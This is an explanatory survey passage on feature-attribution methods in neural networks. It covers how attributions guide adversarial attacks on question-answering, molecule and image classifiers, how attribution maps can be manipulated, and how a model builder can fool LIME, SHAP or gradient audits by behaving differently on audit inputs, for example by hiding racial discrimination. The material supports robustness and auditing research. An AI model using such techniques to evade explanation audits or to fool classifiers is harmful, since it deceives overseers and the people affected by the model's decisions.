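To measure this across the dataset, Mudrakarta and colleagues devised an overstability test. They ranked words by how often each had the highest attribution in a question, deleted all but the top few from every question, and recomputed the accuracy. Keeping only the word "color" preserved more than half of the original accuracy.

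That result is less striking than it sounds, because the network retained 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all. It was right about 27% of the time on empty questions, and half of its original accuracy is about 30.6%, so the word "color" had to add only about 3.5 percentage points. All of that gain came from questions that contain "color", since every other question was now empty. The larger finding is that the network could get this many answers right from the photograph and common answers alone.

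The next five words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the network uses such words to determine the type of answer, such as a colour or a number, and then picks an answer of that type to suit the photograph. This would often give a correct answer. For example, if a photograph shows one large red bus, "red" is a good answer to most questions about colour, whatever their subject.

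They then replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently got little attribution, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". Averaged over ten such nouns, the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This measures insensitivity, not an error rate, because many of the new questions have no right answer and the network still had to choose one from its list. A stricter test would replace the subject with another object in the photograph that changes the right answer.

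### Prefixes that should change nothing

For the opposite test, Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote three phrases that add nothing to a question's meaning, using generic words with high attribution. They put each phrase in front of every question, and did the same with three control phrases made of words with low attribution.

| Phrase before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
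| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| All three attack phrases together | 19.0% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| All three control phrases together | 46.9% |

"Together" most likely means that the network gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly with each of the three phrases. Suppose each phrase makes the network fail on a different one of four questions. Accuracy is then 75% with any single phrase but 25% for the three together, because the network answers only one question correctly with all of them. Mudrakarta and colleagues call the combined result a "union" without defining it, but their numbers fit this reading. On this reading, 19% is the network's accuracy against an attacker who can try all three phrases on every question. Someone who habitually starts questions with one of these phrases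 would get the right answer about a third of the time.

The phrases also tended to cause errors on the same questions. If each had caused errors independently, and none had corrected a wrong answer, the model would have answered only about 10% of questions correctly with each of the three phrases.

The control phrases make this good evidence for the attributions. Any unfamiliar opening might lower the network's accuracy, and the controls did, but by much less than the attack phrases. Two of the controls are shorter than any attack phrase, which may account for part of the difference. But the attack phrase "in not many words" and the control "answer this for me" both have four words, and the first lowered accuracy by 28.6 points and the second by 11.3. The exact size of the gap means little, because there were only three phrases of each kind, all written by hand.

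Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried similar phrases on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. The attributions came from a different network trained on a different dataset, but the trigger words still carried over to some extent. The accuracy of a network called Pythia fell from 53% to 42.3% with "in not many words" and to 46.3% with "answer this for me". Joining two attack phrases into one prefix lowered it to 38.2%, close to the 35.4% it scored on empty questions.

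Pythia did not show the same overstability. When Halbe replaced words in the questions with low-attribution words that changed the meaning, Pythia mostly answered "unanswerable", which is the right response to nonsense. The network had learned to use that answer because many VizWiz questions are unanswerable. But it also used the answer too often, giving it to 97% of questions with the joined prefix, up from 58%. For a blind user, a refusal is annoying but safer than a confident wrong answer.

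### Tables and paragraphs

Mudrakarta and colleagues applied the same procedure to Neural Programmer, a network that answers a question about a table by choosing a short sequence of operations and columns. Four attack phrases, each placed before or after the question, together reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while two control phrases together reduced it to 27.1%. The attack had more chances to succeed because it used twice as many phrases, but single phrases also differed, with the most damaging attack phrase reducing accuracy to 10.0% and the most damaging control phrase reducing it to 29.5%.

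The attributions also showed that the network had reached some right answers in the wrong way. For a question about which nation had won the most gold medals, the word "gold" triggered the operation "first", which takes the first row of the table. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of their medals. Accuracy fell to 23% on altered versions of the tables, where the changes included reordering the rows. To address this, a developer can train on reordered tables. Another network for the same task gained 7% in accuracy from training on altered tables.

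For questions about a paragraph of text, Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict when an existing attack would succeed. The attack adds a sentence to the paragraph that resembles an answer to the question but leaves the true answer unchanged. They expected it to fail more often if the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question. In 1,000 trials, the attack failed 63% of the time when such a word was missing and 40% otherwise.

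For example, one question was where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" had high attribution. An added sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not fool the network, but a version that kept "Australia" did. But the researchers also moved the successful sentence to the front of the paragraph, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the word. The 1,000 trials have a similar weakness, because a sentence that keeps more of the question's words looks more like an answer and might fool a network whichever words have high attribution. Ruling this out would require comparing added sentences that share equally many words with the question but differ in whether those words have high attribution.

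### Molecules with known rules

In the question-answering tests, people judged which words ought to matter. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, avoided such judgements by inventing 16 rules for whether a molecule "binds" to an imaginary protein. Each rule was based on the presence or absence of up to four chemical groups. They labelled real molecules by each rule and trained two kinds of network on the labels. Each dataset contained equal numbers of molecules with every combination of the groups in its rule, which should have made it hard for a network to succeed by learning only part of the rule.

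The networks classified new molecules almost perfectly. McCloskey and colleagues then used IG to check whether the attributions fell on the right atoms. Their attribution score is the probability that a random atom from a required group has a higher attribution than a random atom outside the group, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For groups that the rule forbids, they first reversed the signs of the attributions. The table shows four of the rules and gives results for a graph convolution network, then a message-passing network. Classification scores use the same scale.

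| Rule for binding | Classification | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 / 1.0 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 / 1.0 | 0.89 / 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.77 / 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.60 |

The attribution scores were generally lower for rules with more parts, although the networks classified almost as well. Either the networks had learned something other than the rules, or they had learned the rules correctly and IG's attributions were misleading.

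A low score can't settle which, because even a correct network may get one. Suppose a molecule has ten atoms, four of them in the required groups. The network detects the groups perfectly, but IG gives all the credit to two of the four atoms. This can easily happen, as we saw with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where IG gives all the credit to one of two necessary inputs. The two credited atoms outrank all six atoms outside the groups, and the other two tie with those six at zero. Counting ties as half, the score is $(12 + 6)/24 = 0.75$.

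McCloskey and colleagues therefore looked for molecules that would expose a wrong rule. One molecule satisfied the rule in the last row of the table because it had a primary amine (a nitrogen with two hydrogens), an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) and a phenyl (a ring of six carbons). The network correctly predicted binding with a probability of 0.97, but some of the attribution fell on ring atoms irrelevant to the rule. The researchers changed those atoms and put an extra carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still had all three groups, so the right answer was still "binds", but the network's predicted probability of binding fell to 0.20.

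In another case, attribution fell on a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen) that the rule didn't mention. Changing the double bond to a single bond lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.018, even though the molecule still satisfied its rule. The researchers found at least one such attack for every rule without a high attribution score.

### What a successful attack proves

The attack on the amine molecule shows that the network had not learned the rule. A network that had learned it would have given both molecules a high probability, because both satisfy it. This conclusion would hold even if someone had found the second molecule by luck, so it doesn't depend on IG.

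The attack also supports the attribution map, though less conclusively. The map indicated that the network was using atoms outside the rule, and the prediction collapsed when the researchers changed those atoms. If the map had been wrong about them, changing them should have had no effect. The misplaced attribution had seemed a possible error in the method, but it helped reveal an error in the model.

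But a fragile network might also fail after changes to other atoms, in which case the map contributed little. One could test this by comparing guided edits with unguided ones of the same size that also preserve the rule. If 12 of 20 guided edits fooled the network, the map would be informative if only 2 of 20 unguided edits did so, but would add little if 11 did. The control phrases provided this kind of comparison for questions, but McCloskey and colleagues report none for molecules. They also don't report searching equally hard for attacks on the networks with high attribution scores. And since they changed the ring atoms and added a carbon in the same edit, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

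McCloskey and colleagues also tried the method on a real drug target, ADRB2, a receptor for adrenaline. Chemists hypothesise that molecules bind to it because they contain a benzene ring with a two-carbon chain leading to a positively charged nitrogen group. They relabelled an existing dataset according to this hypothesis and trained a network on it. The network's classification score was a perfect 1.0, but its attribution score was 0.11, so atoms outside the hypothesised structure usually outranked those inside it. Only the charged nitrogen group consistently received high attributions.

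This suggested an attack in the other direction, using a molecule that breaks the rule but keeps the nitrogen group. The network gave the original molecule a probability of 0.999 and the altered one 0.995, although according to the labels the altered one should not bind. This is overstability, as when a network answers "very" no matter how the question about the bricks changes.

The test shows that this network can't learn the hypothesised rule from the dataset, even when every label follows that rule. It doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. Still, a chemist would have good reason to distrust a similar network trained on the real measurements for these molecules, since the same gaps in the data might cause similar errors.

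### What a failed attack proves

If the edited molecule had kept its probability of 0.97, there would have been several possible explanations. IG might have highlighted atoms that don't matter. The network might have used those atoms, but other features of the molecule might have been enough to keep the probability high without them. Or a slightly different edit might have worked. One failed edit doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show that the network learned the right rule.

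Many failed edits would be more informative if the edits were a random sample. If 30 randomly chosen edits of some kind all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such edits would succeed. But McCloskey and colleagues chose their edits by hand, looking for patterns in the attributions of several molecules. They had good reason to involve a person, because carelessly removing an atom can create a chemically impossible molecule, and the network may then react to the impossibility. However, a search by hand can show only that a fault exists, not how common it is, and its outcome depends on the searcher's skill and patience.

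Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recorded successes and failures of such searches. They asked trivia enthusiasts to write quiz questions that a computer would get wrong but people could still answer. The writers saw the computer's current guesses, and the words that had most influenced those guesses were highlighted. One writer saw that "ellipse" and "parabola" were leading the computer to the correct answer, "conic section". After the writer replaced the phrase containing them with a formula, the computer answered "sphere". Another writer repeatedly edited the highlighted words without fooling the computer, then gave up.

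The 1,213 finished questions worked well overall. One network that the writers had never seen got 32.4% of the first batch right, compared with 54.1% of ordinary questions. In a separate trial, people found the new questions no harder than ordinary ones. But every writer saw both the guesses and the highlights, so the study can't show how much the highlights contributed.

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, counted failed attacks as well as successful ones. For each of 276 questions about a paragraph, they predicted that the network would resist all of several added sentences if the question's names and numbers had enough attribution, computed on the original text.

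| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome | 52.1% |
| The network's confidence | 58.3% |
| IG | 61.6% |
| LIME | 67.7% |
| Attribution to pairs of words | 70.0% |

IG's lead over confidence is about the size of the sampling error. The other two methods did better, but all these numbers are slightly inflated because Ye and colleagues chose each method's cutoff to give the best result on the same questions. Attributions therefore contain some information about which attacks will work, but far too little to replace trying the attacks.

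In one of their examples, an attribution map suggests an attack that fails. The question is whether two films are both documentaries, and the network correctly answers yes. It still answers yes when "documentary" is changed to "romance" in either or both of the films' descriptions, even though IG highlights the word in each and a reader would naturally conclude that the network compares the two. IG measures the effect of a word relative to a blank, and a network can respond to the presence of a word regardless of which word it is.

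### Better negative examples

The molecule attacks suggest fixing the model by adding training examples on which the wrong rule fails. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, tested this fix with rules that each required three chemical groups. They used simpler models, such as logistic regression and random forests, whose input is a list of the fragments in each molecule. Their attribution method finds a set of fragments that produces nearly the same prediction by itself.

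These models also classified molecules very well while relying on the wrong atoms. One rule required a benzene ring, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group, but benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with binding. Benzene rings were also common in molecules that didn't bind, so a model could do well while giving the rings little weight. Sundar and Colwell added negative examples with only two of the three required groups. A model has to detect whether the third group is present to classify these molecules correctly.

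With the new examples, the models missed fewer of the atoms in the rule, and the attribution scores rose. But the attributions still included irrelevant atoms, and the researchers could still construct molecules that the models misclassified. The researchers trace much of the remaining error to correlations between chemical groups. In their molecules, ethers often connect an alkyne to a benzene ring, so an ether is a good sign that both are present even though ethers aren't part of the rule. Negative examples that lack one required group don't remove this correlation, so the dataset would also need binding molecules without ethers and non-binding molecules with them.

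McCloskey and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their attacks succeeded even though the training data contained every combination of the groups in each rule, including molecules that lacked just one. Balancing these groups does not balance the molecules' other features, and nobody can list every feature that might correlate with the label. Attributions can at least narrow the search to features that the model seems to use.

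### Whether current models use the question and the image

The question-answering networks of 2018 are long obsolete. Current vision-language models are much larger and were trained on vast amounts of text as well as images. Researchers have tested whether these models ignore parts of their input, mostly by editing the input without computing attributions first.

The recent evidence on question words is thin. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, added unnecessary details to 1,000 questions, such as an object's shape or where a person was standing, and checked that people still gave equivalent answers. On questions answered with yes, no or a number, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.3% to a loss of 13.1% across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These effects are much milder than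 those of the 2018 prefix attacks, though Shah and colleagues didn't use attributions to choose the most damaging words. They tested oversensitivity and did not delete or replace important words, so the results don't show whether these models are overstable like the 2018 network.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles of question and image in the 2018 test. In *Mirage*, they gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos, and without mentioning that anything was missing. On average the models retained 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and they often described details of pictures they had never received.

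Part of this comes from guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without images and 76.0% with them, so it retained 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would get 25% right, so it retained only 45% of its advantage over chance. The models therefore do use images, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. The result is more informative about the benchmarks, whose questions and answer options reveal a lot about the correct answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it beat all the leading models and the average radiologist on that benchmark's hidden test.

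A better test of whether a model uses an image is to change the image so that the right answer changes. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, took photographs containing an object and asked open models whether it was there. They then blacked out either the object's exact shape or a box around it, or replaced the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

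| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The two middle columns are weak evidence of a fault. A black silhouette of a baseball glove still looks like a glove, and a black box on a photograph of a baseball player may well be hiding one. The last column is stronger evidence because the right answer is now no, yet the models output yes in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene presumably suggested that the missing object was present. With no image, the models' accuracy fell to near chance, so they were using the photograph but often relying on the scene instead of the object.

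Models can also ignore a detail that contradicts what they have learned about the world. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of images that differ in the number of things to count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich edited to have three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, counted correctly in 138 of the 197 original images. It gave the same answer for the edited versions of 131 of those 138.

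Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the count from the activity of each layer. In about half the cases where the model gave the familiar count, the correct count was clearly readable at some intermediate layer, before later layers came to favour the familiar one. An attribution map that highlights the ostrich's legs could therefore be correct about where the information came from without showing that the third leg had no effect on the answer. As with the word "documentary", the developer has to make the edit to find out.

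*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) measures how often such insensitivity occurs. It blurs the image region that a question is about, rather than making an edit designed to change the answer, and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. Across six open models and three benchmarks, the probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one of the models, they changed that little for only 6% of the questions.

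Some of this stability is harmless, because a blurred dog may still be recognisable. For one model, the questions with the least movement had an error rate of 10.5% on one benchmark, compared with zero for those with the most. On another benchmark, the rates were 15% for the least movement and 25% for the most. An answer that stays the same after blurring is therefore not necessarily wrong. To find out whether the model used the object, a developer still has to replace it with something that makes the old answer false.

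## Pixel changes guided by attributions, and pixel changes that alter attributions

The attacks on questions and molecules needed a person to read the attributions and think of an edit. For images, a program can do both. It computes how each pixel affects the class scores, changes the pixels that seem most likely to cause an error, and repeats until the network misclassifies the image. With a different goal, the same kind of program can alter the attribution map while the prediction stays the same.

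### Choosing pixels by their slopes

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. The attacker knows the network's weights and wants it to assign a picture to a chosen wrong class, the target $t$. The Jacobian is the table of gradients of every class score $F_j$ with respect to every pixel $x_i$. For each pixel, the attack computes the slope of the target's score and the combined slope of all the other scores:

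$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

A pixel's selection score is $a_i \times |b_i|$ if $a_i$ is positive and $b_i$ is negative, and 0 otherwise. A pixel therefore qualifies only if brightening it raises the target's score and lowers the others.

Take a constructed example with two classes, in which the attacker wants the network to read a 4 as a 9.

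| Pixel | Slope of "9" | Slope of "4" | Selection score | Slope of 9's lead over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The attack picks A. Pixel B would increase the 9's lead slightly faster, but the selection score, a strict rule of thumb, rejects B because B also raises the score for 4. A developer explaining an error would subtract one class's gradients from the other's, which would rank B first.

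The rule for selecting pixels was so strict that very few qualified, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs. In their example, one pixel has slopes of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but the pair has slopes of 4.5 and −5.9 and a score of about 26.6. The attack turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the gradients and repeats this until the network outputs the target or 14.5% of the pixels have changed. It recomputes the gradients because they describe only small changes, and turning a black pixel white is the largest change possible.

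Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 handwritten digits, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine digits. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The changes appear as white speckles. People still identified about 90% of the digits correctly when up to 14% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. When the attack darkened pixels instead of brightening them, it succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

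Without a comparison with randomly chosen pixels, the success rate doesn't show how much the selection score contributed. Some indirect evidence suggests that the score finds meaningful pixels. When Papernot and colleagues started from a black image, the pixels chosen for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 formed recognisable digits. The share of pixel pairs with a positive score at the start also roughly predicted how easy an attack would be, so a tester could use it to find vulnerable classes before running any attacks.

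The attack does not scale well. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes it as very slow. A digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and so about 11 billion pairs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) avoids the search by changing every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. It uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size, so it doesn't rank the pixels.

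### Disrupting the features that matter

An attacker who knows a network's weights can nearly always fool it, but the attack is harder when the weights are secret. The attacker then constructs adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different network trained for the same task, and hopes that they also fool the target. The usual starting point is the momentum iterative method (MIM, also called MI-FGSM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. Its images fool the surrogate almost every time but often fail on the target, because they rely on quirks that only the surrogate has.

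Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tried to avoid those quirks by attacking features inside the network that probably matter to any classifier. Their attack, FIA, makes 30 copies of the picture, each with a random 30% of its pixels blanked out. For each copy it computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the activity of a middle layer, and it averages these gradients into a weight $\Delta_j$ for each feature $j$. It then changes the pixels, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels each, to make the weighted activity as small as possible:

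$$\min_{x^{\text{adv}}} \sum_j \Delta_j\, f_j(x^{\text{adv}}).$$

Suppose two features have activities 3 and 2 and weights 0.8 and −0.6, so their weighted sum is 1.2. An attack that lowers the first activity to 1 and raises the second to 4 brings the sum down to −1.6, weakening the evidence for the correct class and strengthening the evidence against it. Each term in the sum is gradient × input, applied to an internal feature instead of a pixel. Averaging over damaged copies plays much the same role as the noise in SmoothGrad.

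Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, objected that these gradients can saturate, and used integrated gradients (IG) instead. As the picture fades in from black, a neuron's attribution accumulates the product of two rates: how fast the neuron's activity changes, and how strongly the output responds to the neuron. Computing this exactly would take nearly a million gradient operations at each step. Their attack, NAA, averages the two rates separately and multiplies the averages, which takes one:

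$$A_j \approx (y_j - y_j') \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m),$$

where $y_j$ and $y_j'$ are the neuron's activities for the picture and for black, and $x_m$ is the picture at step $m$.

This shortcut is exact only if the two rates are uncorrelated along the path. Suppose there are two steps, and the output's response to the neuron is 1 at the first and 0 at the second. If the neuron's activity changes at a rate of 2 at both steps, the average product and the product of the averages are both 1. If it changes at a rate of 4 and then 0, the average product is 2, but the shortcut still gives 1. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the early and late parts of a network are independent. But both rates depend on the same picture at the same step, so they may be correlated, and the approximate attributions may not add up to the output.

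The table shows how often images made using Inception-v3 fooled three other networks in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The last network had adversarial examples in its training data, which makes it harder to fool.

| Attack | How it treats internal features | Inception-v4 | ResNet | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Ignores them | 41.1% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
| NRDM | Distorts all of them | 61.3% | 50.8% | 5.1% |
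| FIA | Weights them by averaged gradients | 83.2% | 71.6% | 20.0% |
| NAA | Weights them by approximate IG | 85.0% | 77.1% | 31.5% |

MIM is itself guided by the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel. Comparing FIA with NRDM is more informative, because NRDM also disturbs a middle layer but doesn't distinguish important features from unimportant ones. Wang, Guo and colleagues also found that weights from the averaged gradients did much better in every case than weights from the gradient of the clean picture.

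Their results also show that an attack can improve considerably on MIM without weighting features. PIDIM, which combines random resizing with patch-shaped changes, fooled Inception-v4 70.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% for MIM and 83.5% for FIA. Adding PIDIM to FIA raised the rate to 87.8%.

### How these attacks do on vision transformers

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reran many attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit of 16 brightness levels. ViT and PiT in the table are vision transformers.

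| Attack | Use of attributions | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | None | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% |
| FIA | Averaged gradients weight the features | 40.2% | 12.6% | 19.9% |
| NAA | Approximate IG weights the features | 38.2% | 19.5% | 29.6% |
| MIG | IG sets the direction of each pixel's change | 52.1% | 24.8% | 36.5% |
| SIM | None; averages gradients over rescaled copies | 52.1% | 24.5% | 36.9% |
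| BFA | Refined version of FIA's weights | 84.8% | 52.7% | 73.2% |
| MEF | None; seeks images whose neighbours also fool the surrogate | 91.4% | 68.4% | 80.8% |
| OPS | None; combines transformations with random changes | 98.7% | 90.6% | 95.3% |

FIA did worse than the plain momentum attack on both transformers, and its large lead on Inception-v3 almost disappeared. In 2021, with a ResNet-152 surrogate, FIA had fooled Inception-v3 85.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the momentum attack. The surrogates differ, and Wang, Guo and colleagues had found that FIA depends heavily on which layer it attacks, so a poor choice of layer could explain part of the drop. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports much higher rates against five vision transformers. In three sets of attacks, FIA succeeded between 31.2% and 84.8% of the time, and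 NAA beat it on every transformer. A success rate for one of these attacks is evidently hard to interpret without the surrogate and settings.

MIG, the attack from *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2023), uses IG and clearly beats MI-FGSM. The benefit probably comes from averaging gradients, and calling the result an attribution adds little. SIM gets nearly identical results without any attribution, by averaging the gradient over copies of the picture with their pixel values scaled down. If IG starts from black, it also averages gradients over dimmed copies of the picture, so the two attacks do almost the same calculation.

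The main danger for a robustness tester is stopping too early. Someone who tried only FIA would conclude that images made on a ResNet-50 fool this ViT about one time in eight, when images made with OPS fool it nine times in ten. As with the molecules, a failed attack proves little, at least until the tester has tried strong attacks of other kinds. The success rates also don't account for computing time, and many of the stronger attacks compute several gradients for every step. A tester who has the network's weights should attack it directly, and use surrogates only to estimate what an outsider could do.

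A high transfer rate also doesn't show that the attributions were faithful. FIA averages out the surrogate's peculiarities because they don't help against another network, but a developer debugging the surrogate would want to see them.

### Moving the map and keeping the label

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) attacked attribution maps. They searched for a change $\delta$ to the image that makes the new map as different as possible from the old one, without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$ or altering the predicted class. One version of the attack lowers the attributions of the pixels that ranked highest. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version shifts attribution into a region the attacker has chosen.

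Each version takes up to 300 small steps, using the gradient of the map with respect to the pixels. Because the map is itself based on a gradient, this is a gradient of a gradient, which is zero in a ReLU network because the slope is constant between kinks. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search. The resulting images also worked on the original network.

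"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Changing pixels by at most 8 brightness levels, too little to notice, could move the highlighted area from the object to something irrelevant. In one photograph of a truck, the targeted attack moved it to a cloud above the truck with all three methods, while the network still output "trailer truck". The network's confidence generally changed little in these attacks. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

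Random changes also altered the attributions. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved each pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. For comparison, two unrelated maps of a 50,000-pixel picture would overlap by only about 2%. The maps also kept their overall shape under random noise, so a person would usually have reached the same conclusion by reading regions of the map, but not by reading individual pixels.

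Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragility belongs to the network, not the attribution methods, because a gradient map correctly gives the network's slopes at the original and altered images, and those slopes differ. The fragility is still a problem for a doctor who takes the highlighted area as the place to biopsy.

### Why a small change can swing the gradient

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can produce practically any attribution map. In one example, the map displayed text stating that the explanation had been manipulated, while the network's output stayed almost constant. They traced this vulnerability to the geometry of the network's output.

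Images with the same output lie on a contour in the space of all images, like points of equal height on a map. The gradient at each point is perpendicular to the contour. An attacker who moves along the contour leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient changes direction only where the contour bends.

How far the gradient turns depends on how sharply the contour bends and how far the attacker can move the image along it. This distance can be long because an image has so many values. Changing each of 150,528 values by 8 levels moves the image by $8 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 3,100. If the contour bends like a circle of radius 3,100, moving that far along it turns the gradient by one radian, or 57 degrees. If the radius is 100 times larger, the gradient turns by about half a degree.

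Ghorbani and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change:

$$\nabla F(x + \delta) - \nabla F(x) \approx H\delta.$$

A linear model has a Hessian of $H = 0$, so changing the input cannot alter its gradient map. In a model with a single curved unit, $g(w^\top x)$, changing the input by $\delta$ produces a relative change in the gradient of $w^\top\delta\, g''/g'$. This grows with the number of pixels if the attacker matches the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight. However, the relative change is the same for every pixel, so the whole map gets brighter or dimmer without changing its pattern. Moving the highlights requires a network with several units that respond differently.

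Dombrowski and colleagues' bound on how far an attribution map can move depends on the curvature, and ReLU networks have kinks where the slope jumps. Computing the map with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, in place of ReLU smooths these kinks because the slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1. When $z$ goes from −0.05 to 0.05, the slope of ReLU jumps by 1, but the slope of softplus with $\beta = 10$ rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. A smaller $\beta$ makes the map even steadier.

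However, the map now describes a slightly different network. With too much smoothing, this substitute may no longer make the same predictions as the original, so a developer should compare their predictions before relying on the map. Smoothing also does not correct a map that is stable but misleading.

### Models built to look harmless

In the attacks described so far, the attacker changes the image. Someone who builds the model can instead make it produce reassuring explanations for unaltered inputs.

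Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble the real data. A lender that wants to hide that it rejects applicants by race could train a detector to distinguish real applications from artificial ones, then apply the racist rule to the real ones and a harmless rule, based on some irrelevant feature, to the artificial ones. LIME would fit its linear model mostly to the harmless rule's outputs and so assign race little importance, although race decides every real case.

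Later defences mostly try to make the artificial inputs realistic enough to evade the detector, or look for signs that a model treats real and artificial inputs differently. Realistic sampling needs a good model of the data, which is easier to get for a short application form than for photographs, and the lender can respond with a better detector. In 2021 Slack and colleagues published a method that adds uncertainty estimates to LIME and SHAP explanations. These estimates help when an explanation rests on too few samples, but if a model consistently gives harmless answers to the samples, the explanation could still be false and have low estimated uncertainty.

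Gradient methods are vulnerable for a related reason. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that if real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, a model's slopes at right angles to that surface can take any values without affecting its outputs on the data. Suppose two pixels are always equal in real images and a model computes $f = x_1$. For any number $c$, the model

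$$g = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

gives the same output on every real image. With $c = 0$ the gradient is (1, 0), with $c = 1$ it is (0, 1), and with $c = 5$ it is (−4, 5). The builder can choose whichever looks best.

One defence is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. Here the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and projecting any of the three gradients onto that line gives (0.5, 0.5). No one can write down the surface that real photographs lie on, so in practice the auditor has to estimate it. IG is also vulnerable, because its path from a black image runs through dimmed pictures that may never occur in use, and the builder can train the network to behave differently on them.

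### How stable maps are without an attacker

Most developers care more about ordinary changes, such as a slightly tilted camera or a compressed file. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared maps before and after five such changes: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brightening, noise and JPEG compression. They counted a pair of images only if the network's top class was the same for both. This rule is sensible, and earlier stability tests often lacked it. If the prediction changes, the map should change too, so including such pairs makes a method look unstable when it is working correctly.

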